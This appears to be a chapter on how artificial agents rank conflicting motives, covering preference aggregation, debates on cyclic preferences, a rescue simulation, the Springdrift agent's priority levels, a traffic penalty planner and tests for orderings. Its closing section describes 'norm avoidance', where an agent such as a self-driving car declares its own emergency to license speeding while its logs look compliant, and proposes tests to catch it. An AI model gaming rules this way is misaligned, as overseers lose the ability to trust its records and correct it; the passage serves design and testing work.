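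Suppose one ranking reverses margins of 10 and 2, and another reverses margins of 5 and 8. Kemeny selects the first because its reversed margins add up to 12 rather than 13. Squaring the margins before adding them (p = 2) gives 104 and 89, so the second ranking is selected instead. A larger p gives more weight to the largest reversal, which is 10 in the first ranking and 8 in the second. Ranked pairs therefore suits a designer who most wants to avoid overruling a large majority, while Kemeny suits one who wants the least disagreement overall.

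Kemeny is slow for long lists. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, which a program can check one by one, but twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The problem is hard even with only three sources. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) proved this, settling a question that had been open for 25 years. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) independently proved the same result and showed that it holds even when the sources split two to one on every pair, as in the book example.

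Madarasi also uses an older result showing that no repair is necessary if more than two-thirds of the sources agree on every pair, because the majorities then cannot form a cycle. A source with a consistent ranking can support at most two of the three comparisons in a three-option cycle, so the three majorities average at most two-thirds of the sources. Majority rule can fail with three sources because a two-to-one majority does not exceed this limit. With four sources, three-to-one majorities on every pair would be enough to rule out a cycle.

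The guarantee fails if the agent records only the large majorities and leaves the other pairs unranked. For example, if four sources rank four options as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, the result is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three to one.

### Whether cyclic preferences can be rational

All of these repairs treat a cycle as a mistake, but some philosophers think it need not be one. If they are right, an agent that removes a cycle from its user's preferences may be replacing reasonable preferences with ones the user does not have.

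In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a man wearing a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He gets $10,000 each time he advances it by one setting and cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he prefers each setting to the one below it. But at 1,000 he would give back the $10 million to return to 0. His preferences form a cycle of 1,001 settings, even though no single preference looks foolish.

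Quinn thinks the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will want to go one step further when he reaches it. This solution changes how he acts on his preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

Defenders of transitivity can reply that neighbouring settings are not quite alike, even to him. There must be a lowest setting that he can tell apart from 0, and the setting just below it feels the same as 0. He can therefore distinguish these two neighbours by comparing each with 0, even though he could not tell them apart directly. Defenders can also argue that if each setting's pain had a fixed price, the price at 1,000 would be more than $10 million, so at least one of the thousand steps would add more than $10,000. He would be wrong to take that step, although he might be unable to find out which one it is.

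Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels question whether each option has a fixed value. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes an example from Rachels in which outcome A is a year of excruciating agony, B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, C is 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense again, and so on to Z, 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each outcome seems better than the next, because a slight reduction in pain does not make up for a hundredfold increase in duration. Yet A seems worse than Z. Pummer notes that Temkin based his 1996 argument against transitivity on an example from Rachels.

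Temkin (2014) distinguishes two views of what makes outcomes good in *Rethinking the Good*. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's value depends only on its own features, so "better than" is transitive. On the Essentially Comparative View, which Voorhoeve (2013) explains in *Vaulting Intuition*, an outcome's value can also depend on the alternative it is compared with. For example, duration might matter most when comparing two pains of almost equal intensity, while intensity might matter most when comparing agony with mild pain. The professor's contracts have the same structure, with rank and pay in place of duration and intensity.

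*Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample* suggests that the cyclic intuitions could come from the way people evaluate episodes of pain, and from their frequent habit of simplifying a choice by relying on how similar the options are. If so, the intuitions are weaker evidence that betterness itself is cyclic. But this explanation does not identify which judgement in the chain is false, so it may not persuade someone who finds all of them convincing.

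Broome defends transitivity as part of the meaning of comparatives. If one person is taller than a second, who is taller than a third, we know without measuring that the first is taller than the third, and he thinks "better than" works the same way. He also distrusts intuitions about very large numbers, and it is hard to believe that anyone can imagine 10⁵⁰ years of pain. This doubt applies less to Quinn's example, which uses ordinary numbers. Temkin's followers can also reply that the meaning of a word cannot settle how values work. If an option's value depends on what it is compared with, "better than" may be less like "taller than" than it seems.

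#### The cyclic money pump

The practical argument against cycles is that they can cost an agent money. In the contract example, the dean charges the candidate $20 each time she exchanges her contract for one she prefers. She goes from full to assistant to associate and back to full professor, paying $60 to end up with the contract she started with.

This money pump fails if she knows what is coming, because she can refuse an exchange that would lead to a loss. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) gives a version for agents who look ahead. Applied to the contracts, it has three offers, which she knows about from the beginning. She starts with the full professorship, and accepting any offer ends the sequence.

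| Step | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professor, having paid $20 | She goes to step 2 |
| 2 | Associate professor | She goes to step 3 |
| 3 | Assistant professor | Full professor, having paid nothing |

At step 3 she would accept, because she prefers the assistant professor's pay. At step 2 she would therefore be choosing between associate and assistant professor, and would take associate. So at step 1 she is in effect choosing between paying $20 to remain a full professor and becoming an associate professor. She prefers to remain a full professor, so she pays the $20, although she could have kept her contract for free by refusing every offer.

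An older foresight pump assumed that the agent would keep trusting her own rationality after making an irrational choice. The new pump avoids this assumption because the rational choice at step 1 ends the sequence. Thornley's policy for gaps, never to choose an option worse than one already turned down, does not help her because it relies on transitive strict preferences. Once she refuses to pay $20, each remaining contract is worse than one she has turned down, so the policy would forbid all of them.

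She could still escape by planning to refuse everything and keeping to the plan, much as Quinn recommends. Gustafsson objects that a rational choice should depend only on the options still open to her, and at step 3 she prefers the assistant professorship. By contrast, *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010) argues that it is not irrational to have intransitive preferences or to choose based on them.

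Describing the options more finely can also remove a cycle. "Full professor when I could have been an assistant" might count as a different outcome from "full professor when I could have been an associate", and then there is no cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that unlimited redescription would make any sequence of choices rational. It allows two descriptions to count as different outcomes only if it can be rational not to be indifferent between them. On Temkin's comparative view, the option not taken might sometimes make such a difference, so this reply will not persuade everyone.

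The money pump shows that an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money when somebody else controls the offers. It does not show that a year of agony is better than 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain, or that one of the other judgements in Rachels's chain is false.

#### What a designer can do

The majority cycle in the book example is probably not a rational one. Each supplier beats the next in two of the three rankings, but nobody has judged each supplier to be better than the next. Repairing the cycle therefore overrides none of the user's considered preferences, although every repair overrules some of the sources.

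A cycle in the user's own ordering needs more careful handling. The same 2010 chapter discusses Chrisoula Andreou's suggestion that procrastination works like the self-torturer's device. Taking one more evening off makes no noticeable difference to a paper, but after a hundred evenings off it doesn't get written. An agent that generates its goals afresh every evening would take the evening off each time.

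Breaking the cycle at an arbitrary evening would be hard to justify to the user. The agent could instead ask the user to compare whole schedules, such as finishing in May with ten evenings off or in June with thirty. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that there are several ways to find the best option in a whole spectrum, whether or not betterness is transitive. Once the user has chosen a schedule, the agent can adopt it as an intention that takes priority over the desire for one more evening off.

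## Testing an ordering in working agents

A designer who has ranked the motives and dealt with any gaps and cycles still doesn't know how the agent will behave, because two rankings that seem equally sensible can give very different results once the agent has deadlines to meet. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues measured such differences by running five agents with different priorities on the same 1,000 maps in the rescue simulation with John and Sheila.

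One reason to let an agent depart from its instructions is that the people instructing it are busy. In an earlier paper, Munoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) mention experiments in which users controlling several drones at once failed to steer them around a dangerous area.

### The rescue experiment

Each map is a 20 × 20 grid with one rescue vehicle, five victims, five hazard zones of 4 × 4 cells, and a safe haven in the lower right corner. The vehicle can carry two people at a time, and the user assigns it one of the victims. Every victim has a deadline of 45 time units, after which the vehicle can no longer rescue them. The vehicle completes its assignment if it picks up the assigned victim before the deadline and delivers them to the safe haven.

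Entering a hazard cell violates a norm in both conditions, but it takes extra time in only one of them (six time units instead of one). Comparing the conditions separates the effect of obeying the norm from the effect of avoiding slow cells.

All five agents start with the same plan, a list of steps for rescuing the assigned victim, and may change the list as they go.

| Agent | When it departs from the plan |
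|---|---|
| Amoral | Never |
| Utilitarian | To pick up another victim, if this raises its utility |
| Deontic | To replace its next step, if another step leads to a state that the norm ranks higher |
| Utilitarian-deontic (UD) | To pick up another victim, if this raises its utility and the norm allows it |
| Dutiful | As UD, but only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time, and at most once per mission |

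The utility of a state is:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

An agent that uses this formula considers a detour only when its next step is a move, it has room on board, and a waiting victim is within five cells. It predicts the state it would be in just after picking up that victim, and makes the detour if U is higher in that state than in the current one. Afterwards it resumes its search for the assigned victim. A five-cell detour over clear ground gains 50 points for the passenger and loses 5 for the time, so it nearly always looks worthwhile unless someone's deadline passes on the way.

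| Agent | Assignments completed, hazards slow the vehicle | Assignments completed, hazards cost no time | Norm violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% | Some |
| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 63.3% | Most, when hazards slow the vehicle |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% | None |
| UD | Low, but above the utilitarian agent | 50.7% | None |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% | None |

When hazards slow the vehicle, the deontic agent completes more assignments than the amoral agent, even though completing assignments is the amoral agent's only goal. The amoral agent takes the shortest route, so it loses time in the hazard zones and misses deadlines. When hazards don't slow the vehicle, the amoral agent never fails, while the deontic agent still fails 19% of the time.

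Those failures probably happen because some assigned victims start inside zones that the norm-following agents never enter. Five zones of this size cover at most 20% of the grid, and about 18% on average because they can overlap. If the maps place victims at random, the norm would therefore leave about 18% of assigned victims unrescued, and these would be the people in the most dangerous places.

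### What protecting the assignment changed

The dutiful agent rescued the most victims when hazards slowed the vehicle. When hazards caused no delay, it averaged 1.540 rescues per mission, against 1.361 for the UD agent. Excluding assigned victims, the UD agent averaged 0.854 rescues per mission and the dutiful agent 0.729. Over 1,000 missions, protecting the assignment was therefore associated with about 125 fewer rescues of other people and 304 more rescues of the assigned victim.

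The dutiful agent rescues more people than the UD agent, despite its extra restriction, because it looks further ahead. The UD agent calculates utility only up to the moment it picks up the extra victim, so U does not yet include the 100-point loss if the assigned victim's deadline will pass ten time units later. The dutiful agent checks whether it can still reach the assigned victim. An agent that calculated utility over the whole mission might gain much of the same benefit without any commitment to the user, but the experiment did not include such an agent.

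The limit of one detour per mission also complicates the comparison. The vehicle has two places, so an agent limited to one extra passenger always has room for the assigned victim, whereas the UD agent can fill both places with other people. To measure the commitment's own effect, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues would have to apply the limit to both agents or to neither.

### How the rescue motives match obligations, norms and desires

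The assigned task is closest to an obligation because the agent owes it to a particular user. Avoiding hazards is a norm, and rescuing the other victims corresponds to a desire in the sense that nobody has told the agent to do it. On this reading, the dutiful agent ranks norms ≻ obligations ≻ desires, and the UD agent ranks norms ≻ desires ≻ obligations.

Dignum and colleagues would call both of these agents social, although one completed 81.1% of its assignments and the other 50.7%. They call an agent "dutiful" if it puts obligations first. Such an agent would enter a hazard zone only if it had no other way to reach the assigned victim. None of the five agents behaves this way. The amoral agent comes closest, but it ignores the norm even when a clear route would be just as quick.

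The match is weaker in other respects. The agent faces no penalty for failing its assignment, and the hazard norm belongs to no particular group. The worst fit is between rescue opportunities and desires. Most people would regard saving a stranger nearby as a duty, and Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe the conflict as one between the user's task and moral obligations. On that view, choosing between John and Sheila is a conflict between two duties to save a life, and John comes first only because the user named him.

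### Fourteen levels of priority

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that uses large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and runs for weeks with a permanent memory. Before it sends an email or uses a tool, it can check the action in two stages.

1. A language model scores the action on features such as "no internal URLs", giving each an importance and a degree of departure from what the operator wants. The program multiplies the two numbers for each feature, adds up the results and divides by the highest possible total. If the score is below 0.35, the action goes ahead.
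2. Otherwise, the program turns the flagged features into statements on the user's side. It compares each with the statements in a file that the operator wrote in advance, and then approves the action, asks for a revision or blocks it.

Every statement has one of 14 levels, including ethical (6000), legal (5000) and professional (2000). It also has a strength ("required", "ought" or "indifferent") and a mark for whether the action is possible. The higher level prevails, and strength decides between statements on the same level. A filter keeps actions with only trivial faults from reaching this fixed hierarchy, so a trivial legal point should not defeat an important professional one.

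Brady tested the second stage on all 84 kinds of statement, which form 7,056 pairs. Every pair produced a result, the result was the same each time, and making a statement stronger never weakened its position. He says the test covers the formal behaviour of the rules, not how safe the agent is in use.

The published counts also point to a fault that these checks missed. Under the written rules, an impossible statement on either side ends the conflict, so this rule should apply to 5,292 pairs. The program applied it to only 3,528, exactly the number of pairs in which the *user's* statement is impossible. The operator's statements seem to keep their full force even when they are impossible or the operator has marked them as indifferent, an explanation that also fits the other counts.

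Two of Brady's worked examples are also inconsistent with each other. In one, the agent refuses to send an unreviewed report to a client because a legal requirement outranks the request. In the other, it agrees to research EU regulation for an internal briefing, although a legal requirement outranks that request too. Brady says it agrees because the legal rule blocks an action only if the request *overrides* a legal requirement. But the request to send the report did not override one either, so by this reasoning the rule should not have blocked it.

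The agent also ran for 23 days with one operator. Of 4,835 safety evaluations, 594 resulted in requests for changes and 1,208 in rejection of the action. Brady attributes the high proportion to active development, when he was still adjusting the thresholds. He does not report how many rejections were correct.

### Penalties for breaking rules

In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) rank plans instead of statements. In their main example, a self-driving car crosses a small town and gets between one and three penalty points for each rule it breaks. Speeding by 20 mph or more adds three points, as does entering a street marked "Do not enter".

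The controller sets one of two modes. In an emergency, the car minimises travel time and uses penalty points only to break ties. Otherwise, it minimises penalty points and uses travel time to break ties. On one route, the emergency plan takes 30 time units and incurs 15 points, because the car enters a forbidden street and speeds on all four roads. The ordinary plan takes 67 time units and incurs no points.

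Neither mode trades time against points. An emergency car would accept any number of ordinary points to save one time unit, and an ordinary car would accept any delay to avoid one point. The planner of Shams and colleagues makes such trades, because it subtracts penalties from the value of the goals. Tummala and Inclezan suggest an intermediate mode, in which the car minimises points within a time limit.

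They treat harm to people separately. Rules about pedestrians and school buses carry a special penalty of 50 points, and the program rejects every plan that incurs it, even in an emergency. When some harm is unavoidable, they suggest minimising it instead.

Because the penalty is capped at three points per road, driving even faster adds no points once a car is 20 mph over the limit. On two of the roads in the emergency plan, the car drives at 45 mph where the limit is 15. At 85 mph it would take half as long on those roads and still get three points on each. By the paper's figures, the plan would then take 20 time units instead of 30 for the same penalty, unless something else in the simulation limits the car's speed there.

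Tummala and Inclezan compared their program with an earlier one that ignored penalties and, in its emergency setting, chose the plan with the fewest steps. In six of 13 traffic scenarios, the new program's emergency plan was longer because the car stopped for people or school buses. The new program took longer to compute its better plans, needing between 3.6 and 18.6 seconds per traffic scenario, while the old one needed less than two. A later improvement reduced the new program's time to six seconds or less. In a simpler simulation of rooms and locked doors, the new program was faster, at under half a second against 2.3 to 3.4 seconds.

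| | Springdrift | Penalty framework |
|---|---|---|
| What decides a conflict | The higher of 14 levels, then the stronger statement | Penalty points and time, in an order set by the mode |
| Conflicting rules with no ranking between them | Two or more equal conflicts lead to a revision | Assumes that there are none |
| Measured | Formal properties over 7,056 pairs, and activity over 23 days | Computing time and plans in 27 scenarios |
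| Proposed but not measured | That the levels make the agent safer | That experts could set suitable penalties, and that the modes resemble how people treat rules |

If two rules conflict and nobody has ranked them, the penalty framework produces two solutions, one that permits the action and one that forbids it. Tummala and Inclezan regard this as a flaw in the policy and leave it to future work. It may well be a flaw in traffic law, but when the conflict is between an agent's own motives, the missing ranking can accurately reflect that the agent doesn't prioritize one over the other.

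### Six tests for an ordering

A designer can test an ordering before the agent has done any harm. The tests require only a set of sample conflicts and a way to run the agent on them repeatedly.

| Test | Expected result | What a different result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Permute the order of comparison | The same options remain permitted in every order | A cycle, or a choice that depends on position in a list |
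| Add an irrelevant option | The agent does not choose it, and its choice among the others stays the same | Scores that depend on which options are present, or a cycle |
| Improve one option slightly | The option never loses ground. A tie breaks in its favour, and a gap may remain | A scoring error if it loses ground, or a gap stored as a tie if a trivial improvement always decides |
| Search for cycles | None | Majorities that conflict, or pairs ranked on different grounds |
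| Swap two neighbouring sources | Only conflicts that involve both sources change | A ranking that has no effect if nothing changes, or a motive filed under the wrong source if other conflicts change |
| Replay past conflicts | The same decisions, except where the designer meant to change them | Hidden randomness, missing records, or a side effect of a new priority |

When permuting three options, the program can try all six orders, but with ten options it has to sample. The designer should also shuffle the rules in the file and, for an agent built on a language model, the options listed in the prompt. If the agent picks at random between tied or unranked options, the test should compare the sets it picks from, not the individual picks.

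A designer can test an ordering by adding an option that every source ranks below an existing one, such as paying a debt a day late for the same amount. In the rescue simulation, this could be a victim whose deadline has already passed. The addition lowers U by 100 both before and after any detour, so no decision should change. If one does, the program is probably comparing U after the detour with a fixed threshold instead of with U before it.

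**Improving an option.** Brady's check that a statement never drops in the ranking when it is made stronger is one way to test an ordering by improving an option. Large improvements are worth trying as well as small ones. If the agent still returns a neighbour's magazine on time when it could instead see a sister for the first time in ten years, its ranking takes no account of how strong the desire and the obligation are.

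A search for cycles should cover the rules as well as the options. In the penalty framework, designers rank rules in pairs, and a rule is inactive whenever the condition of a preferred rule holds. If three rules form a cycle and all their conditions hold, each rule deactivates the next and none of them applies. The car can then break all three without receiving any penalty points, so testers couldn't detect the fault from its penalty total.

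**Swapping sources.** The two sources being swapped have to be next to each other in the ranking. If the designer swaps the highest and lowest of three, both also change places with the middle one, so the outcome of any conflict may change. Changing the UD agent into the dutiful agent swaps obligations and desires, and the only other difference is the limit on detours.

In language models, the source of a motive can be easier to change than its rank. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) varies the source across two versions of 40 scenarios. Instructions drive the agent's conduct in one version, and pressure to meet a performance target drives it in the other. An agent that behaves well in only one version is sensitive to the source of the motive, whether or not its designer intended that.

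To replay an old decision, the agent must have stored everything it used to decide, including its priorities at the time. Springdrift keeps append-only logs and regular copies of its whole state, so an operator can reconstruct an old decision. But a language model may score the same email differently on another day, so the designer should replay the rules with the stored scores and test separately how much the scores vary. Running both of Brady's worked examples through the same version of the legal rule would show which of the two verdicts that version supports.

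Examining past conflicts will not reveal an agent that has learned to prevent conflicts. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this *norm avoidance*. The agent gets around the norms, much as a learning agent may find a way to collect its reward without doing the task. For example, the self-driving car's controller decides whether there is an emergency. If the car could declare one itself, it could give itself permission to speed whenever it was late, and the log would record correct behavior in an emergency.

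The designer can catch this by testing two versions of each exception, one triggered by an outside event and one that the agent can trigger itself. Alcaraz varies his test cases this way, and also varies whether the agent could have reached its goal without breaking any norm. If the car declares emergencies mainly when it is late, the designer should take that decision away from it.
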